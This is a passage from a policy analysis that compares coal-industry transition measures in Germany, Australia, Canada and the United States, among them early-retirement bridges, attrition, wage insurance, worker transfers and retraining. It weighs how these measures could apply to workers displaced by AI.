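The €13.9 billion comes to about €420,000 for each of the 32,800 people who worked in the industry in 2007. After adjusting for inflation and the exchange rate, that is roughly twice the upper estimate of what a displaced British miner lost. On these figures, Germany could have closed the pits at once, compensated every miner in full and still saved money, but the figures leave out some costs of a quick closure. Germany would have had to pay to make the mines safe in any case, and more than 30,000 people looking for work in the same few districts would have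 made it harder for everyone else there to find a job. Suppliers would also have suddenly lost their main customer.

### The early-retirement bridge in the 2020 coal law

Workers in lignite mines and coal power stations have a similar allowance under the 2020 law.

| | Hard-coal mining, 2007 law | Lignite and coal power, 2020 law |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 50 underground, 57 on the surface | 58 |
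| Job must end by | End of 2022 | End of 2043 |
| Longest payment | 5 years | 5 years |
| Cut in pension for claiming early | 10.8% in a typical case | None, because the state makes up the difference |

Applicants must have worked for one of the affected companies on 30 September 2019, according to *Anpassungsgeld* (2024), a guide by Revierwende, a trade-union project for the coal regions. Staff of subsidiaries and contractors also qualify if their firm earned at least 80% of its 2019 revenue from lignite work. The company must have dismissed the worker because of a closure that the coal law requires. Payments can start up to two years before the closure.

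The state bases the allowance on the pension rights a worker has built up, and employers add to it under their collective agreements. Tasini reports that RWE tops it up to at least 80% of the worker's last take-home pay and also gives each worker a one-off €12,000 before tax. Suppose a 58-year-old excavator driver takes home €3,000 a month and qualifies for a €1,900 state allowance. RWE adds €500 to reach 80%. Over five years, the state pays him €114,000 and RWE pays €30,000 plus the one-off sum. At 63 he can draw his state pension without the usual deduction. He can't return to his old employer, but if he takes a part-time job elsewhere for €1,000 a month, the state reduces his allowance by 30% of those earnings, so he still gains €700.

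A closing unit may employ mostly people in their thirties, while a unit with ten years left has many staff nearing 60. The rules therefore allow an older worker at the second unit to retire and a younger one from the first to take the job, and the company must draw up a staffing plan for these swaps. RWE's agreement makes early retirement the main way of cutting jobs and requires the company to fill the resulting vacancies with younger workers from closing sites, if the move is reasonable for them.

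At the end of 2018, about 28,700 people worked directly in lignite mines and in lignite and hard-coal power stations, according to Agora Energiewende's *Direkt Beschäftigte im Braun- und Steinkohlesektor zum Ende des Jahres 2018*. *Coal Power Generation Termination Act* (Kraemer, 2023) cites an estimate by the German pension insurer that about 20,000 will be eligible for the bridge to retirement. Eligibility again depends on the closing date. Someone who was 39 in 2019 will turn 58 in 2038, the national deadline. In the Rhineland, where RWE plans to stop in 2030, only people who were at least 47 in 2019 will reach 58 by then, although some younger workers can stay on to restore the land.

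The bridge allowance has a budget of about €5 billion, of which €1.6 billion is for lignite mining, according to the science news service idw. Take-up so far reflects the small number of closures, since most of the lignite plants are still running. In April 2025 the government ran out of money it was allowed to commit, with 160 new applications still to approve. Employers had already dismissed these applicants, who had no other state benefit to live on from that month. Parliament had not yet formed a budget committee after the February election, so the finance ministry approved up to €22 million in extra commitments for 2026 to 2030 without consulting one, as it explains in *Vorläufige Haushaltsführung 2025* (2025). In May it had to add another €4.8 million, according to the Bundesrat, parliament's upper house. The law allows the government to grant the allowance from the federal budget but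 does not require it to, so workers who gave up their jobs expecting the allowance depended on officials to find the money each year.

Some economists think the state is paying for early retirements that coal companies would have funded anyway. MCC's *Coal power companies to profit from early-retirement programme* (2019) presents research by a Berlin climate institute and the federal employment agency's research arm, based on social security records. According to a German summary on idw, more than half of lignite workers in the Rhineland and Lusatia were already retiring before 58 at their company's expense. The researchers projected that the companies would have spent €1.7 billion on these retirements by 2038. The planned allowance would shift that cost to the state without shrinking the workforce any faster.

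The researchers assumed an allowance of 85% of previous pay, as the coal commission had proposed. Under the final law, companies share the cost by topping up a smaller state payment, so they probably save less than €1.7 billion. A company's own scheme could also fail if the company does, and these companies are losing their main business. idw also reports a criticism that is harder to answer, that the allowance does nothing for workers in their forties and encourages skilled people to stop working in regions such as Lusatia that are short of them. The researchers preferred wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone moves to a lower-paid job.

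### How quickly a workforce shrinks by itself

If a share $q$ of workers leaves each year and the employer replaces none of them, the workforce after $t$ years is

$$N_t = N_0\,(1-q)^t$$

and the time it takes to halve is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-q)}$$

If people work in a trade from age 20 to 60 and their ages are evenly spread, one worker in forty retires each year. A few more leave for other reasons, so $q$, the share who leave each year, is about 3%.

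| Share leaving each year | Example | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | A lifelong trade with few quits | 23 |
| 8% | German hard-coal mining, 1990–2005 | 8 |
| 16% | German hard-coal mining, 2005–2018 | 4 |
| 20% | Average call centre in 17 countries | 3 |
| 30% | A high-turnover call centre | 2 |

If Germany's hard coal workforce had shrunk by 3% a year, it would have fallen from 32,800 in 2007 to about 23,500 by 2018. It actually fell to 4,125, so early retirement and moves to other employers must account for most of the additional 19,000 or so departures.

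The call-centre average comes from *The Global Call Center Report* (Holman, Batt and Holtgrewe, 2007), which surveyed almost 2,500 call centres. Average turnover ranged from 4% a year in Austria to 40% in India. American trade surveys often report more than 30%. At that rate, a company could replace half its agents with software in two years without dismissing anyone.

The formula makes shrinking a workforce through attrition look easier than it would be, because turnover is highest among new recruits. Suppose 50 of 100 agents are recent hires with a 50% chance of leaving each year, and the other 50 are settled staff with a 10% chance. Average turnover is 30%, but if hiring stops, most of the recent hires soon leave and turnover falls towards 10%. After five years about 31 agents are left, whereas the formula, which applies the 30% rate every year, predicts 17. Turnover figures also usually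 include dismissals and promotions, so fewer people leave voluntarily than the figures suggest.

People also quit less when other jobs are scarce. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 3% of American workers quit each month in early 2022, about 2% in 2025 and under 1.5% at the low point of 2009. If AI reduced hiring in call centres and offices at the same time, turnover of 30% might fall to 20%, and halving the workforce would take three years. A rule that let employers cut jobs only through attrition would therefore slow the cuts in a bad job market, when workers most need the delay. It would also give employers a reason to drive people out by giving them worse shifts or moving the office far away.

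### Closing the door to newcomers

The main objection to attrition is that it protects current workers by shutting out those who would have followed them. The Ruhr's decades of high unemployment are consistent with that objection. Wong and colleagues find that support in European coal regions limited poverty and unemployment but mostly failed to move workers into secure new jobs. Even EURACOAL, which represents coal companies, warns that early retirement leaves younger employees at risk of unemployment.

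How much newcomers lose depends on how fast the work is shrinking compared with normal turnover. If an employer needs a share $g$ fewer workers each year and dismisses nobody, its hires as a share of the workforce are

$$h = q - g$$

A call centre with 30% annual turnover that needs 10% fewer agents each year still hires two people for every three who leave. An accounting firm with 10% turnover and the same fall in demand for staff hires nobody. Neither firm makes anyone redundant, but new graduates lose a third of the openings at the call centre and all of them at the accounting firm.

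In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for this pattern in monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll processor. They grouped occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. From late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 6%, while employment of older workers in the same occupations grew by 6 to 9%. When they compared workers within the same firm, so that a company's general troubles would not distort the result, employment of young people in the most exposed jobs had fallen 13% relative to the least exposed. Young workers lost ground in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, such as programming and customer service, but not where AI mainly assists people. Pay barely changed, so employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer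 people rather than cutting pay. The later Stanford estimate that Lichtenberg reports puts the employment gap at about 19%.

Critics have mostly attacked the timing. Advertisements for software jobs began to fall in the spring of 2022, when American interest rates were rising and ChatGPT had not yet been released. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and new recruits are the easiest to do without. Comparing workers within a firm cannot fully rule out over-hiring as a cause, because a firm that over-hired may cut back on junior programmers but still need junior nurses or mechanics. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the pattern remains when they leave out technology companies and computing jobs.

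Other studies found little or no effect. Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025), at the Yale Budget Lab, reported that the mix of occupations in the United States had changed only slightly faster since 2022 than during earlier waves of technology. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys about chatbot use in Denmark to official records and found no measurable change in pay or hours. But neither study is well suited to detecting harm to people still trying to enter exposed occupations. Workers under 26 are a small part of any national total, and the Danish study surveyed people who already had jobs in those occupations.

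*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) provides better evidence on the mechanism, using résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms. After firms adopted generative AI, they employed fewer junior workers relative to firms that had not, while senior employment continued to grow. Nearly all of the difference came from slower hiring, with little sign that more juniors were leaving. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so adopters may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway. Still, the growing gap in the payroll data and the fall in hiring at adopting firms make it likely that AI explains at least part of the decline. If so, some American employers are already shrinking by attrition, with no agreement in place and no plan for the people they would otherwise have hired.

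Missing a first job usually does less damage than losing a long-held one. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadian graduates who entered the job market in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first, and that the gap closed within ten years. British miners who lost their jobs lost four to six years' pay. A 22-year-old can also switch fields more easily than a 45-year-old miner. But the Canadian graduates could move into better jobs once the recession ended, and someone who trained for work that AI has taken over may never get that chance. A hiring freeze also affects a new group of school-leavers and graduates every year.

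### Where attrition could set the pace of AI

A deployment schedule could let employers use AI as they liked but forbid them to dismiss anyone it replaced, so they would save on wages only as people left. Call centres are the most promising place to try this. Turnover is high enough for employers to make large savings within a few years, and most agents don't expect to stay for their whole careers, so cutting openings would close off relatively few long-term careers. The main gap is outsourcing. A bank that hires another company to answer its phones could cancel the contract and buy software, so the rule would have to cover the contractor's staff as well. The German allowance covers contractors' staff if the contractor earned at least 80% of its revenue from lignite, but a similar test would exclude a large call-centre company because it works for many clients.

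Government offices share some of RAG's advantages. They employ many older clerks, and a large authority can move a 35-year-old from a department that is automating to one that isn't. An early-retirement bridge could shrink the workforce faster, but it would be expensive if many of the clerks were planning to retire soon anyway. Small private firms have far less room to move staff between departments.

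Attrition is a poor fit for law, accounting and programming, where junior jobs train people for senior ones. A ban on dismissals would push employers in these fields to make all their cuts in hiring, where the damage already seems to be. Legislators could require firms to replace some of the people who leave, for example one in two. With 10% turnover, the workforce would then shrink by 5% a year and take about 13 years to halve, and the firm would still hire half as many beginners as before. Without such a requirement, a law firm that stops recruiting trainees in 2027 will not appear in any count of layoffs, and by the late 2030s it may have too few experienced lawyers to check what the software produces.

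## Replacing lost wages

Early retirement suits workers who are close to a pension, but a 40-year-old miner whose pit closes needs another job and will probably earn less in it. A government can support him while he looks for work, cover part of his drop in pay once he finds it, or both. The choice depends largely on whether he loses more from being unemployed or from earning less afterwards.

### What German lignite miners stand to lose

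*The Welfare Costs of Job Loss and Decarbonization* (Haywood, Janser and Koch, 2021) tries to measure each part of that loss. It uses the social-security records of everyone who worked in German lignite mining, or for firms serving the mines, for at least six months between 1975 and 2017. The records cover about 147,000 people and show their jobs, pay and unemployment before and after mining. The paper excludes power-station staff because many of them could keep working at plants that burn gas.

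From these histories, Haywood and colleagues estimated how often people lose jobs, find new ones and retire. A job-search model then turns the estimates into the value of a job, which is all the income a worker can expect from now on, with later income discounted at 5% a year:

$$rV = w + \delta\,(B - V) - \rho V$$

Here $V$ is the value of having the job, $w$ the monthly wage and $r$ the monthly discount rate. Each month the worker has a chance $\delta$ of losing the job and a chance $\rho$ of retiring. $B$ is the value of being unemployed, which depends on benefits, the chance of finding work and the value of the job found. A worker who loses a mining job is worse off by $V$ for that job minus $B$.

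Miners earned an average of €2,211 a month in 2010 prices, and those who became unemployed started their next job at about €1,600. At the estimated rates, a miner would lose his job once every 37 years, compared with once every 7 years in the other jobs these people held. Former miners took an average of 3.5 years to find regular work, though this counts people in very small part-time jobs or on training schemes as unemployed.

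Haywood and colleagues estimate the average loss at €155,283, or 5.8 years' pay. To find the causes, they recalculated the loss as if the next job were as well paid as mining, as secure as mining, or both.

| Next job | Loss per miner |
|---|---|
| As in the records | €155,283 |
| Same pay as mining | €128,240 |
| Same job security as mining | €64,800 |
| Same pay and security | €3,411 |

The last row is the remainder, about 2% of the total loss, which is attributed to unemployment itself. On these figures, lower pay and less secure work account for nearly all the loss, and less secure work accounts for the larger share.

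The effect of job insecurity looks overstated, however. Between the first and last rows, the value of being unemployed rises by about €152,000. By the equation above, that should add around €41,000 to the value of a mining job, since miners sometimes become unemployed too. In the reported results it adds €352. The calculation seems to leave out almost everything people earn after losing a job for a second time, which makes an insecure job look far worse than it is. Solving the equations with the study's average wages and rates gives a loss of roughly €80,000, or three years' pay. Lower pay explains about two thirds of that loss and unemployment about a fifth. The finding that pay matters more than unemployment still holds, and it agrees with the evidence on British miners, but job security matters much less than reported.

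Workers aged 31 to 49 lose the most in the study, about €337,000 on average, compared with €198,000 for those over 50 and €148,000 for those under 31. A miner in his forties has reached a high wage and would have kept it for many years, whereas a younger one earns less and an older one will soon retire. The gap between the middle-aged and older workers is probably too wide, because workers under 50 never retire in the model.

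Closing the mines immediately would cost their workers €4.15 billion in total. Later dates cost less because many miners will have retired by then. Without any dismissals, the workforce is projected to fall from 10,829 in 2017 to 4,941 in 2030, and the total loss falls to €2.19 billion for an exit in 2030 and €1.45 billion for one in 2038. Haywood and colleagues say that moving the exit from 2038 to 2030 raises the loss by about a third, but their totals imply an increase of about half. The loss falls by about a third if the exit moves from 2030 to 2038. These totals rest on the same model, so they are more useful for comparing dates than for deciding how much to pay.

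### Paying miners to change jobs

Germany's early-retirement allowance starts at 58, so it misses the group with the largest losses. Haywood and colleagues simulated a form of wage insurance as an alternative. Any miner under 60 who left for a lower-paid job outside coal would receive the full difference in pay for five years. About 63% of those using the scheme would be under 50.

Haywood and colleagues estimate that wage insurance would remove 80 to 99% of workers' losses. By closing date, the reduction is 73% for an exit in 2025, 92% for 2030 and over 99% for 2040. The simulated scheme costs about €0.6 billion whether the mines close in 2030 or 2040. *Coal phase-out could be cheaper than currently implemented in Germany* (von Lampe, 2024) compares this with the €1.6 billion that the government set aside for lignite miners' early retirement.

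Those percentages come from a simulation and depend mostly on one assumption. Haywood and colleagues assume that every miner who changes jobs under the scheme loses nothing, even after the payments stop. The share of losses removed is therefore close to the share of miners who leave before the mine closes. But they also attribute the losses to former miners earning less for the rest of their careers, which five years of payments cannot make up for.

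The simulation also assumes that miners who still have jobs would find new ones as quickly as unemployed miners of similar age and education do in a good labour market. Haywood and colleagues also tested the case where they search half as effectively. The cost fell to about €0.5 billion, and the losses avoided were still two to three times that amount, because someone who finds nothing this year can try again next year.

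The scheme would draw workers out of the mines too soon. By 2030 it would cut the remaining workforce by 90%, to fewer than 500 people, who could hardly run the mines. The companies would have to close early or hire replacements, who would then need support too. A government that wanted the coal until 2030 could let each miner claim only when his own unit was about to close, but fewer miners would then have moved by the closing date.

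### Five years on 70% of the old wage

Suppose a miner takes home €3,000 a month, loses his job, and after six months finds another that pays €2,100. While he is out of work, he can get unemployment benefit of 60% of his old pay for up to a year, the German rate for someone without children. If he had kept the old job, he would have earned €180,000 over five years. The table leaves out inflation, pay rises and taxes on the payments.

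| Support | From the new job | From the state | Five-year total | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €113,400 | €0 | €113,400 | €66,600 |
| Unemployment benefit | €113,400 | €10,800 | €124,200 | €55,800 |
| Benefit, then half the pay gap for two years, up to €10,000 | €113,400 | €20,800 | €134,200 | €45,800 |
| Benefit, then the whole pay gap | €113,400 | €59,400 | €172,800 | €7,200 |

Unemployment benefit replaces most of the wages he loses while out of work, but those wages are a small part of his five-year loss. The scheme in the third row is close to the American one, with euros in place of dollars, and still leaves him €45,800 short. The one in the last row resembles the German proposal and nearly closes the gap. It would close it completely if he moved straight from the mine to the new job.

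In the sixth or seventh year his income drops back to €2,100 a month. He then loses another €10,800 a year, minus any pay he regains through promotion. If he loses his job at 40 and works until 65, this continues for almost twenty years, though Haywood and colleagues would count his loss as zero.

### American wage insurance in practice

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme that ended in 2022, offered retraining and extended unemployment benefits to people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Workers aged 50 or over could instead take a lower-paid job and receive half the difference in pay for up to two years. These payments could not exceed $10,000 in total, and the new job could not pay more than $50,000 a year. Between 2009 and 2021, more than 30,000 people received an average of about $5,600 each.

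*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses payroll records for 76,500 people to compare workers who lost their jobs just before and just after they turned 50. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which could lead some people to stop working. To remove this effect, the paper subtracts the result of the same comparison among workers whose firms had applied for trade assistance and been refused.

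During the first two years, workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job than ineligible workers. The difference had disappeared by the end of the fourth year, but over the four years eligible workers had earned $18,260 more, not counting the insurance payments, which is 27% above the $68,630 that ineligible workers earned. Eligible workers found a job about three months sooner, and their starting pay was no lower. Hyman and colleagues suggest that long unemployment itself reduces the wages people are offered, so finding work quickly made up for being less selective.

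They also estimate that the scheme more than paid for itself. The government gained about $10,800 per eligible worker from lower unemployment benefits and extra tax, and probably paid out around $3,000 per eligible worker in wage insurance, since many never claimed. If the scheme led the miner in the example to start work three months sooner, the state would save €5,400 in unemployment benefit and could tax another €6,300 of wages, which would recover much of the €10,000 it paid him.

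About half of the estimated effect comes from the refused group. Two years after the layoff, the share of former earnings that workers had regained rose by 7.0 points at age 50 among those eligible for wage insurance and fell by 7.1 points among those whose firms had been refused. The difference of about 14 points is the right estimate only if disability insurance would have drawn the same share of both groups out of work. The scheme still appears to cover its costs when Hyman and colleagues use the eligible group alone, so the case for it does not depend entirely on that assumption.

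Unlike the wage insurance in the German simulation, American wage insurance helped mainly by shortening unemployment, which Haywood and colleagues consider a minor part of the loss. It did little to replace lower wages because the payments were small and stopped after two years. It also didn't lead more people to change industry, although its supporters had hoped it would.

Other countries had less success. A Canadian trial offered a random sample of displaced workers 75% of the pay gap if they found full-time work within 26 weeks, but few managed it. Germany paid workers over 50 half the gap in the first year and 30% in the second. They had to apply before starting the new job, and few did, even after researchers told them about the scheme. Hyman and colleagues think that such conditions explain the weak results. The American scheme also attracted few people during its pilot phase, when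 it had a 26-week deadline too.

### Alberta and the redwood loggers

Alberta's programme for coal workers mostly replaced income between jobs. The province set up a C$40 million fund, which was about 3% of what it had promised the power companies, or about C$14,000 for each of the 2,890 layoffs that researchers expected by 2023. The fund offered three kinds of payment, along with tuition vouchers.

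| Payment | Who could get it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Income while looking for work | Laid-off coal workers | 75% of earlier pay, including unemployment insurance, for 45 weeks |
| Income until retirement | Aged 53 or over, with ten years at the company and no company pension yet | 75% of earlier pay for 72 weeks |
| Moving costs | Those moving at least 40 km for a full-time job | C$5,000 |

Alberta had not published how many people used each option when the Labour Education Centre's *Workers Perspectives on Alberta’s Coal Transition Program* (2025) came out. None of the 38 coal workers and spouses the Centre interviewed had used the moving money. They said the cost of moving was not why they stayed. Moving would have uprooted their spouses and children, and some stayed because of community ties or poor health. Falling house prices also made it harder to leave. Some kept their homes and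 worked away for weeks at a time.

In the households interviewed, 23 workers had found new jobs, seven had fully retired and four were unemployed. Many of those in work earned less than before, sometimes much less, but most said they had managed. Workers aged 45 to 54 felt too young to retire and too old to start again, which fits the German finding about middle-aged workers. Several people got unexpected tax bills or discovered that their pensions would be smaller. Some lost their health insurance and put off treatment. The researchers began recruiting with people they already knew, so the sample may not represent coal workers in general.

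An Alberta miner who quickly took a job at 70% of his old wage got little from the fund, because its income payments were for people looking for work or waiting to retire. Paying people more while they are out of work also causes problems, as the United States learned from a 1978 program. When Congress enlarged Redwood National Park in California that year, it created the Redwood Employee Protection Program for loggers and mill workers. Those laid off could either receive nearly their full former pay for several years and keep their health and pension coverage, or take a severance payment.

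To avoid case-by-case disputes, the law presumed that the park had caused almost every layoff at an affected company between May 1977 and September 1980. Critics objected that the programme therefore paid people whose jobs a shrinking timber industry would have cut anyway, and that its benefits were so generous that workers had little reason to retrain or accept a lower wage. Wage insurance avoids the second problem because people must take a job to receive it. It avoids the first only if the government can tell who lost a job for the reason the law covers.

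### Wage insurance for workers displaced by AI

Several American organisations now propose wage insurance as a response to AI. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, published an economic policy framework with different measures for different levels of unemployment. At around 5% unemployment, it recommends government-funded wage insurance with a cap and a time limit. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, the cap would be higher and the payments would last longer. Anthropic gives no amounts. It cites the American results and acknowledges that the evidence from Canada and Germany is less encouraging.

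Third Way, a think tank, wants a federal scheme for mid- and late-career workers. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that would combine wage insurance with retraining and longer unemployment benefits. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* instead argues for ordinary unemployment insurance, which already exists in every state and does not depend on why someone lost a job. Congress has shown more interest in collecting data and supporting training. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and jobs between March 2025 and March 2026, mainly for those purposes.

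Wage insurance works only if people can find other jobs, even lower-paid ones. A claims handler who loses her job to software might become a receptionist, but not if receptionists are also losing theirs. The American results come from a very small scheme, for which fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible. Some eligible workers may have found work sooner by taking jobs that other unemployed people would have got. If millions of people had the same insurance, they would compete with one another for jobs, and employers might offer lower wages because they knew the state would make up part of the difference. A deployment schedule could help by limiting how many people had to look for work at once.

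Deciding who qualifies would be harder for AI than for trade. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, federal investigators examined each application and could demand company records, but they still struggled to separate the effects of imports from those of automation. They approved about 61% of applications, and the outcome depended partly on which investigator handled the case. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the programme missed many of the people it was meant to help. Investigators could at least look for rising imports or a factory moving abroad, but with AI they would often have to rely on the employer's explanation. No employer in New York has so far cited AI as a reason on an official layoff notice.

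Congress could do for AI what it did for redwood loggers and presume that AI caused every layoff in certain occupations during certain years. Some people would then receive payments for jobs they would have lost anyway. A simpler rule would cover everyone who loses a long-held job, whatever the reason. It would cost more, but a mechanic whose factory closed needs the money as much as a bookkeeper whose employer bought software. The American estimates also give some reason to think a broad scheme could recover part of its cost.

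Higher salaries would make wage insurance more expensive. Suppose an analyst earning $100,000 takes a job at $70,000. Under the old American rules she would get nothing, because her new job pays more than $50,000. Without that ceiling, she would receive half the gap, at a rate of $15,000 a year, and reach the $10,000 limit in eight months. Covering the whole gap for five years, as in the German proposal, would cost $150,000, or $150 billion for a million such workers. The scheme would also pay most to people who had earned the most. Anthropic's framework says that if displacement lasts for years, benefits should move towards a common minimum, because payments based on former wages become harder to justify. Wage insurance is based on former wages, so it suits a temporary disruption better than a permanent fall in office pay.

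People disagree, even within Anthropic, about how urgent this is. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, an economist at the company, had so far seen no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. However, a scheme set up before large layoffs begin can start paying at once, and it costs little if few people lose their jobs.

Wage insurance would pay nothing to young people who never get a first job, because they have no former wage to insure. Anthropic proposes monthly payments for new workers who cannot find a job after a long search, but only once unemployment reaches about 10%. American firms that use AI already seem to be hiring fewer beginners, even though unemployment is only 4%.

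## Moving workers into new jobs

Wage insurance pays only after a displaced worker has found another job. Governments and employers have mainly tried to help people find one through transfers and retraining. A transfer moves a worker straight into a specific vacancy, usually one that needs similar skills, while retraining teaches the worker new skills before they look for a job. Transfers are safer for the worker, but they depend on another employer having a vacancy.

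### Hazelwood and its neighbours

On 3 November 2016, staff at the Hazelwood coal power station in Victoria, Australia, got a text message asking them to come in for an announcement. Engie, the plant's French main owner, told them that it would close in five months. In June, one of its managers had assured a public meeting that there was no decision to close. *After the Hazelwood coal fired power station closure* (Wiseman, Workman and colleagues, 2020) puts the workforce at 450 people, with an average age of 52 and average service of 25 years.

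Hazelwood was one of four large power stations in the Latrobe Valley, Victoria's coal district. The union proposed that older workers at the other three retire early and younger Hazelwood workers take their jobs. RAG had done much the same in German mining, but it owned all the pits, while the Latrobe Valley plan required separate companies to take on one another's staff. The state government appointed a negotiator, and the operators accepted the plan in March 2017, according to World Resources Institute's *Australia’s Latrobe Valley*. The state budgeted A$20 million and paid A$75,000 for each job that went to a former Hazelwood worker, as Latrobe Valley Express' *Young worker bounces back from uncertainty* reports.

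The scheme aimed to transfer 150 workers. By mid-2019 it had moved 96, according to Charalambous in *Worker transfer scheme extended until August*. Loy Yang A took 49 of them, Yallourn 29 and Loy Yang B 18.

The mining union told a parliamentary inquiry that 230 older workers had formally expressed interest in retiring under the scheme, but the companies decided how many could go. Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the closure of the Hazelwood and Yallourn power stations* puts the final number of transfers at 90. Money doesn't seem to have run short, since 96 payments of A$75,000 come to only A$7.2 million. But an operator lost an experienced employee with each retirement, and it was free to refuse. The operators that did take part were pleased with their recruits. A manager at Loy Yang A told the inquiry that former Hazelwood staff were quicker to train because they already had the skills.

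### The workers who did not transfer

About four in five of Engie's employees did not get a transfer. The state set up a service that gave them and the plant's contractors advice, training and help with job applications, and later opened it to workers from a sawmill that had also closed. How well these workers did depends on the count used.

| Date | Who was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 | About 860 users of the service, from Hazelwood and the sawmill | 306 in full-time work, 35 part-time, 307 casual, 219 looking for work |
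| 2019 | Former Hazelwood workforce | 74% in work or not looking for it |
| March 2021 | Former Hazelwood workers who used the service | 79% in work, 16% looking, 5% retired |

The mid-2019 count is the most informative because it separates casual jobs, which in Australia usually carry no guaranteed hours or paid leave. Only about 35% of the people counted had full-time jobs. The much better 2021 figure includes people who worked only a few shifts a month, and a union official told the inquiry that some people who wanted full-time jobs had found only short-term casual ones. The 74% also includes people who had retired or given up looking. Oxford Economics Australia's *Regional Economic Transition Analysis* (2025) puts the share still unemployed after three years at 26%.

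This happened while the local economy was doing well. Wiseman and colleagues report that unemployment in the wider region fell from 7.8% in the year before the closure to 6.4% in the year after, and stayed around 4% from mid-2018 to the end of 2019. In one year the region gained about 6,600 jobs, many times the number lost at Hazelwood. Unemployment can therefore fall across a region while its displaced workers are still struggling.

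Most of the training was brief. The inquiry lists certificates for working at heights, entering confined spaces and working near railway tracks, which can qualify an experienced fitter to work on a building site but don't teach a new trade. Fewer workers took longer courses, mostly in civil construction. Of the workers the local union council helped find jobs, 46% stayed in mining and energy and 30% went into construction and trades, so most of them probably kept using skills they already had.

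InQueensland's *Clean comes with a cost* (2023) describes research by the Australian institute e61 on power-station closures across the country. Displaced workers' earnings fell by almost 70%, compared with 43% for people made redundant in other industries. A fall that large probably includes many people with no earnings at all, some of them retired by choice, which makes changes in pay harder to trace.

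### What Australian employers must now do

The Hazelwood scheme was voluntary and began only after the closure was announced. The Net Zero Economy Authority Act 2024 requires some help for workers at closing coal and gas power stations. A federal agency, the Net Zero Economy Authority, asks the national workplace tribunal to name the employers that have duties to their staff. These employers can include the owner of the station, the mine that supplies it and other firms that depend on it.

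According to the Net Zero Economy Authority's *Employer obligations guidance*, a named employer must ask affected workers whether they want help finding another job. It must pay towards career advice, financial advice and training, or arrange the advice itself. It must also give workers time off or flexible hours to use this support, let them attend interviews without losing pay, and agree reasonable start dates with companies that want to hire them. Casual and part-time staff have the same rights as permanent staff.

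The act sets no minimum sum for any of this, and an employer can refuse an unreasonable request, such as one that would leave a shift with too few operators to run safely. If the employer and a union cannot agree on the details within three months, the tribunal can decide. But the duties fall on the firms that are losing work. Other employers can get grants for hiring the workers but do not have to hire them, so the act would not have made the Latrobe Valley stations take more people from Hazelwood.

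The tribunal made its first order in November 2025, for 106 employees at Torrens Island B, a South Australian gas power station due to close in 2028 (Tse, 2025, *AGL required to support laid-off workers following ‘landmark’ ruling*). The order includes a pooled redeployment process (InDaily, 2025, *Major win for Torrens Island power plant workers losing their jobs*). The authority has since applied for orders at two coal stations. Its *Further support sought for Yallourn workers* names the owners and 15 suppliers, and its *Eraring application seeks further support for Hunter workers* covers 13 employers with more than 1,300 workers. The Australian Workers’ Union argues in its *AWU submission* (2025) that the process should start automatically as soon as an owner gives notice. All three stations are still running, so there is no evidence yet on whether the act helps people find work.

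Yallourn's closure in 2028 will show whether the Latrobe Valley can repeat its transfer scheme. The parliamentary inquiry expected a second scheme to help fewer people, because only Loy Yang A and B will be left to take workers. Oxford Economics Australia thinks there is room for one because those stations are due to close later, in 2035 and 2047. A 55-year-old who moved from Yallourn to Loy Yang A could work there until retirement, but a 35-year-old would be out of a job again at 42. In the Mining and Energy Union's *Joint Unions Submission Yallourn COI Consultation* (2026), the unions make the more ambitious request that Yallourn's closure be linked to guaranteed opening dates for new projects with well-paid jobs.

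### Alberta's tuition vouchers

Alberta offered its coal workers tuition vouchers of up to C$12,000 each for college courses. At first they could apply only after losing their jobs. From February 2019, anyone with a year's service at a site due to close within five years could use the voucher while still employed, according to the Government of Alberta's *Coal tuition voucher*. There are no official figures on take-up, so the best evidence is the Labour Education Centre's interviews.

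Some workers welcomed the voucher, which could pay for training such as a heavy-truck licence. Others didn't use it because it covered tuition but not living costs such as a mortgage. One worker asked, "who's working to bring in the money you need for your everyday expenses?" They could study while drawing Alberta's 45 weeks of income support, but that would not cover living costs for most of a two-year course. Online study might have let people keep a part-time job, but the voucher was initially valid only at colleges in Alberta. Later it covered courses elsewhere if no Alberta college offered the subject. Ontario's more generous retraining grant pays up to C$28,000 for a course of a year or less and C$35,000 for a two-year course, and students can spend some of it on living costs.

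Of the interviewed workers who had found jobs, five were back at the mine restoring the land. Most of the others were driving trucks, welding, or operating or repairing machinery. Like the German power workers who moved to greener firms, most were doing work similar to their old jobs. In Alberta, retraining seems to have worked best when it added a licence or certificate to experience the worker already had.

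### What retraining adds to earnings

Comparing people who retrain with people who don't can overstate the benefits of retraining if the most ambitious workers sign up first, or understate them if courses attract those who can't find a job. Benjamin Hyman avoided this problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), which covers about 300,000 displaced workers.

Hyman compared the later earnings of workers whose applications for Trade Adjustment Assistance went to lenient investigators with those of workers whose applications went to strict ones. Cases reached investigators more or less at random, so the two groups were much alike, except that the first had a better chance of getting into the programme. The comparison therefore shows how the programme affected the earnings of workers whose cases could have gone either way.

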